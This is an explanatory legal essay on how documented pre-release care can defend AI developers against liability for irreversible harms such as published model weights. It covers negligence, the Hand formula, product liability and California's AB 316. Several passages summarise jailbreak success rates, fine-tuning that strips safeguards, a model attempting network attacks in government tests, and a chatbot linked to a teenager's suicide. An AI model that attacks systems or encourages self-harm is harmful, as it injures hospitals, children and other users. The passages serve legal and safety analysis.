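# Documented care as a legal defense for AI harms that cannot be undone

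## Irreversible AI harms and where prior care can be a defense

Some harms that artificial intelligence causes, or helps people cause, are irreversible. The developer may owe money for the injury, disclosure or release, but it cannot reverse the harm with any later technical step. A developer that faces a lawsuit or fine over such a harm may raise a documentation defense, arguing that it took reasonable care beforehand and kept records of that care. Depending on the branch of law, this defense can defeat a claim, lower a fine, or make no difference.

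Suppose a company trains a language model, tests it and publishes its weights, the numerical parameters that let anyone run the model on their own machines. Two months later, investigators find that a criminal group has retrained a copy to break into hospital networks. The company deletes the files from its page and asks other sites to do the same, but thousands of people, including the criminals, already have them. When a hospital sues, the company cannot repair the harm and can defend itself only by pointing to what it knew and did before publication.

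Something close to the first half of that story happened in July 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23 the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability. CAISI (2026) reported that K3 reached, on average, step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. The strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is evidence that K3 is a danger to small, weakly protected systems, not that it has injured anyone. Moonshot published the weights on July 27, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese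 AI Models*. Anyone who later sued over a break-in carried out with K3 could cite a government test result published four days before the weights were.

### A death, an exposure and a flaw without a fix

People say "it cannot be undone" of quite different situations, and the differences affect what a developer can argue.

In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy, took his own life. He had become deeply attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk with artificial characters. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) recounts that his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google for negligence, product liability and deceptive trade practices, and that a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. The company could redesign the chatbot for its other users, but nothing it did after Sewell's death could undo or lessen that harm.

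Publishing the weights of a model like K3 creates a risk that nobody can undo. It may never lead to any injury, or users whom the developer has never met may injure many people over several years. Leaked personal data creates the same kind of risk once strangers have copied it. Data that a model has absorbed in training is even harder to withdraw, because machine unlearning, the family of methods that try to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model, works imperfectly.

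When a flaw has no known fix, a developer that runs the model on its own servers can still restrict it or switch it off. The flaw is therefore a source of irreversible harms rather than an irreversible harm itself. The standard example of such a flaw is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that sophisticated attackers succeeded around half the time when they had ten attempts. The full *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that attackers still succeeded at a high rate and that progress on worst-case robustness had been slow. The lack of a fix explains why the model failed but not why the company kept offering it to the public, and a plaintiff will press that question. The developer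 loses both options, repair and withdrawal, only when the flawed model is also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and users send in requests, so the developer can tighten a filter overnight, ban an account or end the service. In June 2026, Anthropic disabled its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for every customer in the world. The US Commerce Department had told the company that it needed an export license before any foreign person could use them, and Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

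Publication removes each of those controls. A downloaded model runs without contacting its developer, so the developer has no account to ban and no traffic to monitor. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delist the files, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a significant barrier to many casual users. A motivated person can still find a rehosted or stored copy. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Users can also remove the original safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on examples they choose. Even fine-tuning with harmless data sometimes weakens the safeguards by accident.

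Critics of open release make these points, and so does the Chinese developer Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models itself. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.AI wrote with the social enterprise Concordia AI, states that a company can open a closed model at any time, but nobody can close an open one. It adds that after release the developer can no longer trace misuse back to a source. In a lawsuit, that hurts both sides, because the victim may never learn which model an attacker used, and the developer may have no evidence that it was some other model.

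MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, objects that the helplessness after a model's weights are released is exaggerated. Users must get the weights from a platform and usually run them on rented servers, and American law can reach both the platforms and the server companies. This objection has some merit for the very largest models, since Tse and colleagues concede that serving or retraining them takes substantial computing power and expertise. But while a government could make access harder, that would not give the developer back control or remove copies from servers abroad.

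Theft of model weights has the same effect as publishing them, but without the developer's consent. The care at issue is then the developer's server security rather than its decision to release the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights was known as of December 2025.

### What irreversibility changes in a lawsuit

When an injury cannot be undone, such as the loss of a life or a limb, courts routinely order the responsible party to pay money instead. Irreversibility is not a defense, because if it were, those who caused the worst injuries would pay the least. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) notes that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's suit and four related ones. The settlement left open whether the platform's precautions had been reasonable.

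Irreversibility changes which period of a developer's conduct matters. The developer of a hosted model can defend itself by showing that, after release, it monitored use, noticed the abuse and shut it down within hours. An open-weight developer has little conduct of that kind to show, so nearly all of its defense must rest on what it did before publication. The stakes before publication are also higher, because courts expect more precaution against graver harms under negligence law's cost-benefit test.

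Researchers and developers have been moving their precautions to the same early period for practical reasons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists pre-release testing for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, among the priorities for open-weight models. Tse and colleagues want extra caution to start at lower capability levels for open models than for closed ones, because no later safeguard will make up for a mistake. One precaution is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which this protected against malicious retraining ten times more effectively than defenses added afterwards, though it may weaken useful abilities.

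Moonshot took that course with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. In October 2026 the company said it had removed hacking-related data from the model's training before publishing the weights. According to company figures in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the model scored 81.0 percent on an internal hacking benchmark, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the precaution. A defense lawyer could use that comparison to show that Moonshot took a specific precaution and that it had a measurable effect. But Moonshot also found that the filtered model was still better at hacking than its predecessor, and a plaintiff's lawyer would ask why the company released the model's weights anyway.

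### The legal terms

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care. The plaintiff must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused the injury. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, considers it the only kind of injury liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law. A developer that took reasonable care beforehand was not negligent, however terrible the result. Courts typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to show reasonable care, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024).

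Under strict liability, a defendant pays damages even if it took every precaution. American courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think releasing a frontier model could conceivably join the list, but judges are slow to extend it. Judges also typically decline to hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that have left their control. The loss of control that makes publishing a model's weights so risky may therefore also help shield the developer from strict liability.

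Product liability, the law of defective goods, combines strict liability with negligence-like rules, and the mix varies by state. Most American courts have not settled whether an AI model counts as a product. Ramakrishnan argues that even if it does, product liability would not cover many open-source releases, because it requires commercial sale or distribution.

A regulatory penalty is money the state collects when a company breaks a rule, whether or not anyone was hurt. California requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to report critical safety incidents. It penalizes violations but creates no new liability for harms caused by AI, as *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) points out. A company that tested its model carefully could still owe a penalty for failing to report an incident, while the hospital in the opening example would have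 to seek compensation another way.

Much then depends on which side has the burden of proof. In a civil case, the plaintiff normally has to show that each part of the claim is more likely true than not. If the evidence of carelessness is weak, the developer wins without producing any records, and any it does produce count as evidence in its favor. Ramakrishnan would ease the plaintiff's task by letting the jury infer carelessness from a plain malfunction alone, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to commit suicide. A stronger version of the proposal would require the developer to prove that it had been careful, which would be hard for a company with poor records.

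An affirmative defense is a ground for escaping liability that the defendant must raise, and the defendant bears the burden of proving it from the start. Legislatures can create such defenses or rule them out. For example, a 2025 California statute bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

A rebuttable presumption is a fact that the court assumes until the other side disproves it. A Rhode Island bill that AI Frontiers discussed in 2025 would have helped plaintiffs by having courts presume that an AI system had whatever state of mind the claim required. A legislature could also help developers by having courts presume that a developer took reasonable care if it followed a named safety standard. The injured person would then have to prove otherwise.

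A safe harbor goes further and protects anyone who meets stated conditions from some or all liability. Under SB 3444, a bill introduced in the Illinois General Assembly, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had followed the protocol before release. Carelessness alone would then not be enough for a claim. The bill has not become law. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on May 22, 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's status page, *SB3444*. Illinois did enact a different frontier AI law that year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), it requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires.

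### What prior care is worth under each regime

The table gives the starting position in each regime. Its European rows are based on Articles 82 and 83 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 99 of the EU AI Act and Article 11 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive.

| Regime | Value of prior care | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence (US) | Full answer if the care was reasonable | Records are only partial evidence that it was |
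| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities (US) | Irrelevant | Courts seldom add activities to the list |
| Product liability (US) | Irrelevant under the strict rules, partial evidence under the negligence-like ones | Varies by state; a model may not count as a product |
| Product liability (EU) | Irrelevant to whether the product is defective | A separate defense covers defects that the state of knowledge did not allow anyone to discover |
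| GDPR, compensation | Full answer only if the company proves that it was in no way responsible | The company carries the burden of proof |
| GDPR, fines | Mainly a reason for a smaller penalty | The regulator weighs care alongside other factors |
| EU AI Act, fines | Mainly a reason for a smaller penalty | Does not settle claims by injured people |
| California incident reporting | Irrelevant to a failure to report | Creates no new liability for the harm itself |
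| Illinois SB 3444 (not enacted) | Full answer if the developer published the required documents and followed its protocol | No protection for intentional or reckless harm |

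## How negligence law judges care taken before an irreversible harm

To win a negligence claim, the hospital in the opening example would have to prove duty, breach, causation and a kind of damage that the law compensates. A developer's records of its precautions are relevant mainly to breach, the failure to take reasonable care. They are also relevant to foreseeability, meaning what harm a reasonable developer would have anticipated, which can be an issue in duty, breach and causation.

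### Duty, damage and causation

Defendants seldom dispute that they owed a duty of care. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, describes the modern rule as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. A developer might still argue for an exception. Courts usually impose no duty to stop third parties from doing harm unless the defendant increased the danger, and some courts might find no duty toward distant victims whom nobody could have foreseen at release. The developer's own records can weaken the argument that victims were unforeseeable. If its testers wrote that the model could break into hospital networks, hospitals were foreseeable victims.

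The law readily compensates for death, bodily injury and damaged property, but much less readily for purely financial loss or emotional distress. Ramakrishnan notes that under existing doctrine, a careless developer may owe nothing when its AI sales agent defrauds a customer or its chatbot severely distresses a child with sexualized conversation. He wants courts to close this gap by recognizing a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person did them.

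Creating a risk does not give anyone a negligence claim unless it harms someone. Choi compares this to running a red light without hitting anyone, which may get the driver a ticket but is not negligence. A developer that publishes dangerous model weights therefore faces no negligence suit until someone is hurt. That may happen years later, and the developer will need its evidence of care then.

Causation has two parts. The injury must not have happened without the careless conduct, and the connection between them must not be too remote. To prove the first part when the developer skipped a safety test, the hospital must show that the test would have revealed the danger and led the company to hold the model back or add a safeguard. Showing that the model helped the attackers is not enough. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors strict liability for frontier AI, argues that the opacity of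 AI models can make this causal link difficult to establish.

Ramakrishnan replies that judges have repeatedly relaxed the rules of proof when those rules would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs, most notably in asbestos cases. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is wrongful because it raises the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a judge or jury may conclude that the act caused it. Courts tend to give plaintiffs this leeway when the evidence of carelessness is strong, so a convincing record of care can also help the developer on causation.

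### The Hand formula

The best-known test for breach comes from a case about a barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* lay at a Manhattan pier with a cargo of flour. Its owner supplied a bargee, a man who looked after the vessel, as Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, recounts. The bargee had gone ashore when a tug's crew tried to move the barge, set it adrift and so caused it to sink, according to Casebriefs' *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York, had to decide whether the owner had itself been careless in leaving the barge unattended. He put the question as algebra. Omitting a precaution is careless if

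B < P × L

where B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk completely, so the right-hand side should count only the harm that the precaution would avert.

Juries do not normally perform this calculation. Under California's standard instruction, which Ramakrishnan quotes, they decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted. The formula is useful because it shows what the two sides are arguing about and why irreversibility matters.

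In a hypothetical case, a model has a 1 percent chance of containing a serious flaw that would cause $200 million of harm a year until someone stopped it. A $2 million precaution before release would remove the risk. If the developer hosted the model, it would notice the flaw and patch it within a month, but if it published the weights, the harm would continue for five years, until the model was obsolete.

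| | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the flaw exists | 1% | 1% |
| Harm per year if it does | $200 million | $200 million |
| Time until the harm stops | One month | Five years |
| Expected harm | About $0.17 million | $10 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $2 million | $2 million |
| Careless to omit it? | No | Yes |

The expected harm is $2 million for each year the flaw remains in use, so the precaution becomes worth its cost after one year. A developer of open-weight models might argue that most users switch to a newer model within a year. The plaintiff would answer that criminals can keep using the old one for as long as they find it useful.

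The cost of a precaution includes the benefits that other people lose. Ramakrishnan considers this the main advantage of negligence over strict liability, because developers capture only part of the public's gain from useful models. Removing hacking-related data from training, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, may also make a model less useful to network defenders. If the precaution in the example cost the developer $2 million and deprived legitimate users of $9 million in value, the $11 million total would exceed the expected harm, and omitting the precaution would be reasonable even for published weights.

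### What the formula leaves out

Applying Hand's formula requires knowing P, the probability of harm, but a new model has no accident statistics. In the published-weights case, skipping a $2 million precaution is negligent under the formula only if the chance of a flaw is above 0.2 percent, the point at which the expected harm equals the precaution's cost. Experts could easily disagree about that chance by a factor of ten.

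Uncertainty about the chance of harm does not automatically excuse the developer. Suppose its staff think the chance is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 10 percent. The company could skip the precaution if it considered only the low figure. But the average is about 5 percent, which puts the expected harm at roughly $50 million. A developer that relied on the low figure would have to explain why it dismissed the high one.

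Very large losses cause a different problem, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth $5 billion whose model might cause $200 billion of damage. It can choose among three safety programs:

| Program | Cost | Remaining chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% |

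Under Hand's test, the developer should buy the comprehensive program, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one and averts another $800 million of expected harm. But a purely self-interested developer would choose the basic program and accept the small chance of bankruptcy. The basic program costs $10 million and leaves a 1 percent risk of losing $5 billion, for a total expected cost of $60 million. The comprehensive program costs $200 million, even if it guarantees that no court will find the company careless.

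Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. It could not pay the full damages, so the threat of them deters it too little. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law still gives it a significant reason to take more care, because care might free it from liability, which is not possible under strict liability. His figures support that argument only for the advanced program, and only if the developer expects a court to accept that program as sufficient. He concludes that liability cannot produce adequate care against harms of this size and that much of the protection must come from regulation before release.

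The third omission is the value of waiting for information. If releasing the flawed model is worth $15 million to the developer and the public together, publishing the weights immediately has an expected net benefit of $5 million, since the expected harm is $10 million. A simple comparison between publishing and never publishing would therefore favor publication.

The company could also spend $1 million on three more months of testing, which would show for certain whether the flaw exists. If it does, the company would not publish. There is a 99 percent chance that the test finds nothing and the $15 million benefit follows, so the expected net benefit of waiting is $13.85 million, compared with $5 million for publishing immediately. For the hosted model, immediate release is worth about $14.83 million, so waiting would be slightly worse. Testing first is worth more to the publisher because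 it cannot correct the model after use reveals a flaw, as the host can.

A plaintiff can fit this point into Hand's test by identifying delaying release as the precaution the developer failed to take. Lawyers may overlook this option if they ask only whether the benefits of release exceeded the risks.

### Industry custom and voluntary standards

Developers accused of carelessness often say that they did what their competitors do. Hand also wrote the leading opinion on that argument, the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). Tugboats without working radio receivers missed a storm warning, and the barges they were towing sank. Some tugs carried radios, but the owners argued that there was no general custom of doing so. Hand ruled against them, writing that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Custom is evidence of what reasonable care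 requires, but the court decides what the standard is.

Courts treat written standards in much the same way. Hurwitz and Lu (2026), in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*, surveyed reported American decisions on technologies from vehicles to medical devices. Complying with a standard almost never settled a case, and failing to comply rarely did so by itself. Judges asked whether the standard covered the defendant and the risk at issue, whether it reflected what people knew at the time, and whether an expert witness had applied it properly. The sample is fairly small and leaves out cases that ended without a reported decision, but the pattern fits what courts have said since *The T. J. Hooper*.

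A favorable standard can do little to protect a defendant. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a recent suit over a crash involving the carmaker's Autopilot system, the judge let Tesla cite an engineering classification under which the system needed constant supervision by the driver, over the plaintiffs' objection. The jury still ordered the company to pay more than $240 million.

American AI developers are most likely to cite the AI Risk Management Framework as their standard, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It is voluntary guidance on how to identify, measure and manage the risks of AI systems. Hurwitz and Lu expect that courts may come to ask whether a developer followed it or had an equivalent process. That would help a careful company, especially compared with one that had no process.

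But following the framework cannot prove that a particular release was reasonable. Choi notes that the framework lists broad principles such as safety, privacy and fairness, leaves the choice of measurements and thresholds to human judgment, and acknowledges that experts do not agree on reliable ways to measure them. Two companies could follow it faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same model. Hurwitz and Lu give the example of a companion app for young people. Its developer has a governance process, but the process doesn't cover what the app should do when a user talks about self-harm. Even if the company showed that it had complied, the plaintiff could show that compliance did nothing to address that risk.

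Courts also admit a company's internal rules as evidence, so a developer that adopts a strict policy and then fails to follow it may have given the plaintiff evidence of negligence.

Litigation can also create the custom that later defendants must meet. Wilhelm Röntgen demonstrated medical X-rays in 1895, and doctors were wary of them at first, but American courts began admitting X-ray images as evidence within about two years. Surgeons were soon advised to X-ray every difficult case, even if chiefly to protect themselves, according to a history of the subject that Hurwitz and Lu quote. X-rays became standard practice partly because they were so useful in court. Safety tests that AI developers now run partly with future lawsuits in mind could likewise become the minimum that judges expect.

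Choi suggests judging AI developers the way courts usually judge doctors and lawyers, by the established practices of their profession, which would give custom far more weight. Where a profession has several schools of thought, following a minority one is acceptable. He thinks this may suit AI development better than a single standard of reasonableness, because methods change quickly and experts disagree. Courts could still find obviously unacceptable practices negligent, but developers would have a much safer defense, since they could win by showing that they followed a recognized approach. A plaintiff who argues that the entire industry is careless would lose most of the benefit of *The T. J. Hooper*.

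### When the whole industry lacks a solution

Hand wrote of "available" devices, and the tug owners could have bought radios. Some AI precautions are available in the same sense. Moonshot, for example, has filtered dangerous material out of training data and published a comparison of the results. A competitor that releases the weights of a model trained on unfiltered data cannot defend itself merely by saying that many others do the same, but it can still argue that filtering would have weakened the model's useful abilities too much.

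No developer can fully protect a model against jailbreaks, so failing to do so is not careless. Choi writes that a reasonable developer must know the commonly used techniques but need not adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice. The plaintiff will therefore argue that the developer should not have released the model, or should have released it later, only to selected users, or only on the developer's own servers.

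Weil doubts that negligence law covers that decision. In his view, courts examine the precautions taken during an activity but not the choice to engage in it. A driver who takes a longer route home for the view puts more pedestrians at risk, but no court will call the detour negligent if the driving was careful. By the same logic, a developer that took every known precaution would escape liability when its model did something that nobody knew how to predict or prevent. Weil offers this as a reason for strict liability.

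Ramakrishnan thinks this misreads the law, and precedents support him. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a cricket ball that flew out of the ground and hit a woman, Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket somewhere without substantial risk, they should not play there at all. A developer that said it could not reduce a serious danger but released the model anyway might even expose itself to punitive damages, which courts award to punish reckless or malicious conduct. Ramakrishnan found no AI developer that had answered a complaint about a model's dangerous behavior by calling the behavior impossible to predict or prevent. Those that answered all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

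Ramakrishnan has the better argument on the doctrine, but he concedes that judges sometimes dismiss claims that a product should not have been released before a jury hears them. Judges may feel unqualified to decide whether an entire product should exist, or may defer to what society already accepts. He believes that society tolerates the risks of ordinary driving but not those of releasing a possibly dangerous AI system. That could change as people come to rely on AI systems the way they rely on cars.

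The lack of a solution therefore excuses the developer for failing to fix the flaw, but it also makes the decision to release the model harder to justify. A developer's defense is strongest if it can show that it understood the remaining risk, considered safer forms of release, and had good reasons for the one it chose. Those reasons have to be stronger when the release cannot be reversed.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen the harm

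A person is not careless for failing to guard against something no reasonable person would have anticipated. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that AI tools used at work create problems for this principle. A doctor might rely on a program to recommend treatment because it finds patterns the doctor cannot see, but for the same reason the doctor often cannot tell when it is wrong. If no amount of attention would have exposed the error, the doctor did not breach any duty, and the patient may recover nothing from the doctor.

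Selbst notes that people know a diagnostic program will sometimes misdiagnose and injure patients, but cannot predict which recommendation will be wrong. Existing doctrine would probably treat the injury as foreseeable, even though the user could not have prevented it. Courts would then have to choose between holding users liable for every error and holding them liable for none, and he does not expect them to choose the first.

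Choi would have courts examine how carefully engineers designed, tested, deployed and maintained the system. Engineers can be liable without having predicted exactly how an injury would happen, as long as they should have foreseen its general nature. A company that releases a volatile system without proper controls remains responsible even if nobody expected the system's specific behavior. Ramakrishnan adds that courts do not have to understand a model's internal workings to judge its developer, any more than they need neuroscience to judge a careless driver. They can look at policies, release decisions and accident rates.

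The two accounts mostly fit together because they concern different defendants. A doctor uses the tool one case at a time and cannot predict its errors, while the developer can measure how often it fails across thousands of test cases and decide whether that rate is low enough for release. Selbst's worry applies to the developer only where testing fails, though he notes that AI systems are difficult to test because engineers can rarely take them apart and check each piece.

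His argument is also dated in one respect. He was writing in 2020 about single-purpose tools, and he remarked that a system capable of anything might paradoxically make more kinds of harm foreseeable. General-purpose models are much closer to such a system. A company that sells a model for writing, programming, medical questions and companionship will struggle to argue that it did not foresee harm in one of those areas.

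When an open-weight model causes harm, the developer's best argument that it could not have foreseen the harm is that somebody else changed the model. Choi considers this argument stronger when third parties retrain the model and it behaves quite differently from the original. But malicious retraining is now a well-known danger, so the general risk is foreseeable even when the particular result is not. Records of tests that simulate such retraining would show what the developer had learned about the danger, whether or not that helps its case.

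### Inferring carelessness from the model's behavior

Under a doctrine called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", a jury may infer negligence without direct proof when the accident is of a kind that ordinarily happens because someone was careless. An older version of the rule requires that the defendant had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. That version fits AI poorly, especially models whose weights have been published.

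Ramakrishnan's "malfunction" rule would extend this inference to AI models that behave in a clearly flawed way. He reasons that such behavior usually means the developer either missed a precaution that would have revealed a serious risk or knew of the risk and released the model anyway.

He offers several definitions of a malfunction. It could be behavior that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, such as encouraging someone to commit suicide. It could also be behavior that violates clear public expectations of safety or contradicts the developer's specific intentions for the model. Under the last definition, a published description of how the model should behave would help the plaintiff show that it had malfunctioned.

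The rule would help injured people, who may struggle to find a qualified expert willing to testify against a developer. Most experts in frontier AI work at the companies that build it, and many outside specialists used to work for those companies or depend on them for access to models. Critics of lighter burdens of proof argue that forcing plaintiffs to investigate exposes dangerous corporate conduct. Ramakrishnan answers that it is unfair to make an injured person bear the cost of investigating for the public's benefit, and that plaintiffs will look for evidence of wrongdoing anyway because it can increase their damages, as the suits against OpenAI suggest.

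A malfunction is stronger evidence of carelessness when careful developers rarely have the same failure. Suppose that half of all developers are careless and that a certain malfunction is ten times as common in their models as in those of careful developers. A juror who knows only that the malfunction happened should put the chance of carelessness at ten in eleven, or 91 percent. If the malfunction instead happens eight times in careful developers' models for every ten times in careless developers' models, the chance drops to 56 percent. The inference is therefore strong for gross and avoidable behavior, and weak for something like a sophisticated jailbreak, which works against careful and careless companies alike.

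A record of care could still help the developer. Suppose its testing records persuade a juror that, leaving the malfunction aside, there was only a one in ten chance that the company was careless. By the same arithmetic, the malfunction would raise that chance to about 53 percent, instead of 91 percent. Carelessness would still be slightly more likely than not, but the chance would be close enough to even for other evidence to decide the case.

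Under the milder version of the proposal, the jury may infer carelessness but does not have to, and the plaintiff still carries the burden of persuasion. A developer with good records could win by convincing the jury that it made a serious and well-designed effort to find the failure but missed it. Under the stronger version, the developer must prove that it was careful. It would then rely mainly on its records, and Ramakrishnan expects it would have a small but meaningful chance of success.

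The rule would be less useful to people injured by criminals who used a published model. A model that writes an intrusion program for a user who asked for one has arguably worked as the user intended. If the attacker first removed the model's safeguards, its behavior is weak evidence of how carefully the developer built the original. In such cases the plaintiff would probably still need direct evidence that publishing the model was careless.

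### What California's AB 316 rules out

California has barred one argument by statute, AB 316. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell wrote the bill, the Assembly approved its final version 78 to 0, and it became law on October 13, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). Krell was responding to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide, according to her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

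The statute, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant may not assert as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule covers the original developer, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model, and a business that uses one.

The next subsection limits the ban by letting defendants still present any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability, according to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. They may also present evidence about the comparative fault of any other person or entity, which lets a jury divide responsibility among several parties. The Senate amended the bill on September 2, 2025 to clarify its effect on other defenses and evidence, according to a California Legislature floor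 analysis.

Developers can therefore still use documented care as a defense under AB 316. The law does not make them strictly liable, and a plaintiff suing in negligence must still prove a lack of reasonable care. A developer may respond with its test results, its safeguards and its reasons for releasing the model. It may also argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it. In the hospital's case, the developer could blame the criminals, or the hospital if it had ignored known weaknesses in its network.

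A developer might argue that its model acquired a dangerous tendency that no reasonable test would have revealed. The statute forbids this argument if the developer means that the model acted on its own and the company is therefore not responsible, but allows it as evidence about foreseeability if the developer means that careful engineers could not have anticipated the danger. Courts will have to separate the two, and a developer that can show which tests it ran and what they found will more easily keep its argument to the permitted one.

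## Product liability for defects that could not be found or cannot be fixed

Product liability concerns the condition of a product, not the conduct of the company that made it. Records of care are therefore not a direct defense, as they can be in negligence. They help only under particular doctrines, for example if they prove that no safer design existed or that nobody could have discovered the danger.

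American and European law differ most over a developer that knows of a danger, cannot remove it and releases the model anyway. In the United States, the developer may have a defense if the product is valuable enough and comes with proper warnings. In the European Union, knowing of the danger usually rules out the main defense.

### Garcia and whether a chatbot is a product

An American plaintiff first has to show that a product caused the injury. The best-known ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which Megan Garcia brought after her son's death. The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service and that the alleged harm came from words and ideas, which product liability does not cover. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal trial court in Orlando, treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about defects in the app itself, such as its failure to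 check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations.

That line is hard to draw for a language model, because its output is text. Garcia could argue that the company's training choices had created a character that a child could not safely talk to. The company could reply that she was really objecting to what the character told her son. In 2023, a federal judge in California faced a similar problem in suits claiming that social media apps addict teenagers. The judge examined the apps feature by feature instead of classifying each one as a whole.

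Other courts do not have to follow the *Garcia* ruling. Judge Conway was deciding a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and she applied Florida law. The settlement in January 2026 ended the case before a jury could hear it or an appeals court could review her reasoning. Plaintiffs can cite her careful opinion to argue that a chatbot app is a product, but the question is still open in most states.

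### Safer designs and the state of the art

A product can be defective in its manufacture, its warnings or its design. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from the maker's specifications, as a corrupted copy of a model would, and the maker is liable for the harm this causes however careful it was. Most claims against AI developers would concern design, because the dangerous behavior is present in every copy.

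Many states follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), the American Law Institute's summary of the law. It requires the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk. This test is close to negligence, and it makes experiments such as Moonshot's comparison of filtered and unfiltered training data important evidence about which alternatives would have worked.

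The alternative must also have been feasible when the company sold the product. In *Boatland of Houston v. Bailey* (1980), a fishing boat threw its driver overboard, circled back with the motor running and killed him. His family argued that the boat should have had a switch that stops the engine when the driver falls out. The Texas Supreme Court let the seller show that such switches were not yet available when it sold the boat. The court treated this as evidence of what was possible, not of industry custom.

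Since no known design reliably resists jailbreaks, a plaintiff might propose, as the alternative design, that the developer host the model and keep the weights on its own servers. The developer would answer that a hosted service is a different product, since customers cannot modify it or run it privately, and that the law does not require a company to sell a different product. Courts have not settled whether hosting an AI model is an alternative design or a different product.

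Some states make the plaintiff's task easier:

- Florida's highest court held in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) that a plaintiff can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, without proposing another design. A Florida statute still tells juries to consider the state of the art at the time of manufacture. Both rules would have mattered had *Garcia* gone to trial.
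- In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer may have to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The state's highest court adopted that rule in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). A developer without records of the alternatives it considered would find this difficult.
- New Jersey's highest court held in *O'Brien v. Muskin* (1983), a case about a slippery swimming pool liner, that a jury could find a product too dangerous to sell even if no safer version existed. The legislature later narrowed that rule.

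A manufacturer's knowledge also matters in claims about warnings. *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984) concerned an antibiotic that discolored a child's teeth. New Jersey's highest court required the manufacturer to prove that it could not reasonably have known of the danger when it sold the drug, because the manufacturer was in the best position to know what information existed. An AI developer under the same rule would need dated evidence of what its own tests and the published research showed.

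### Unavoidably unsafe products

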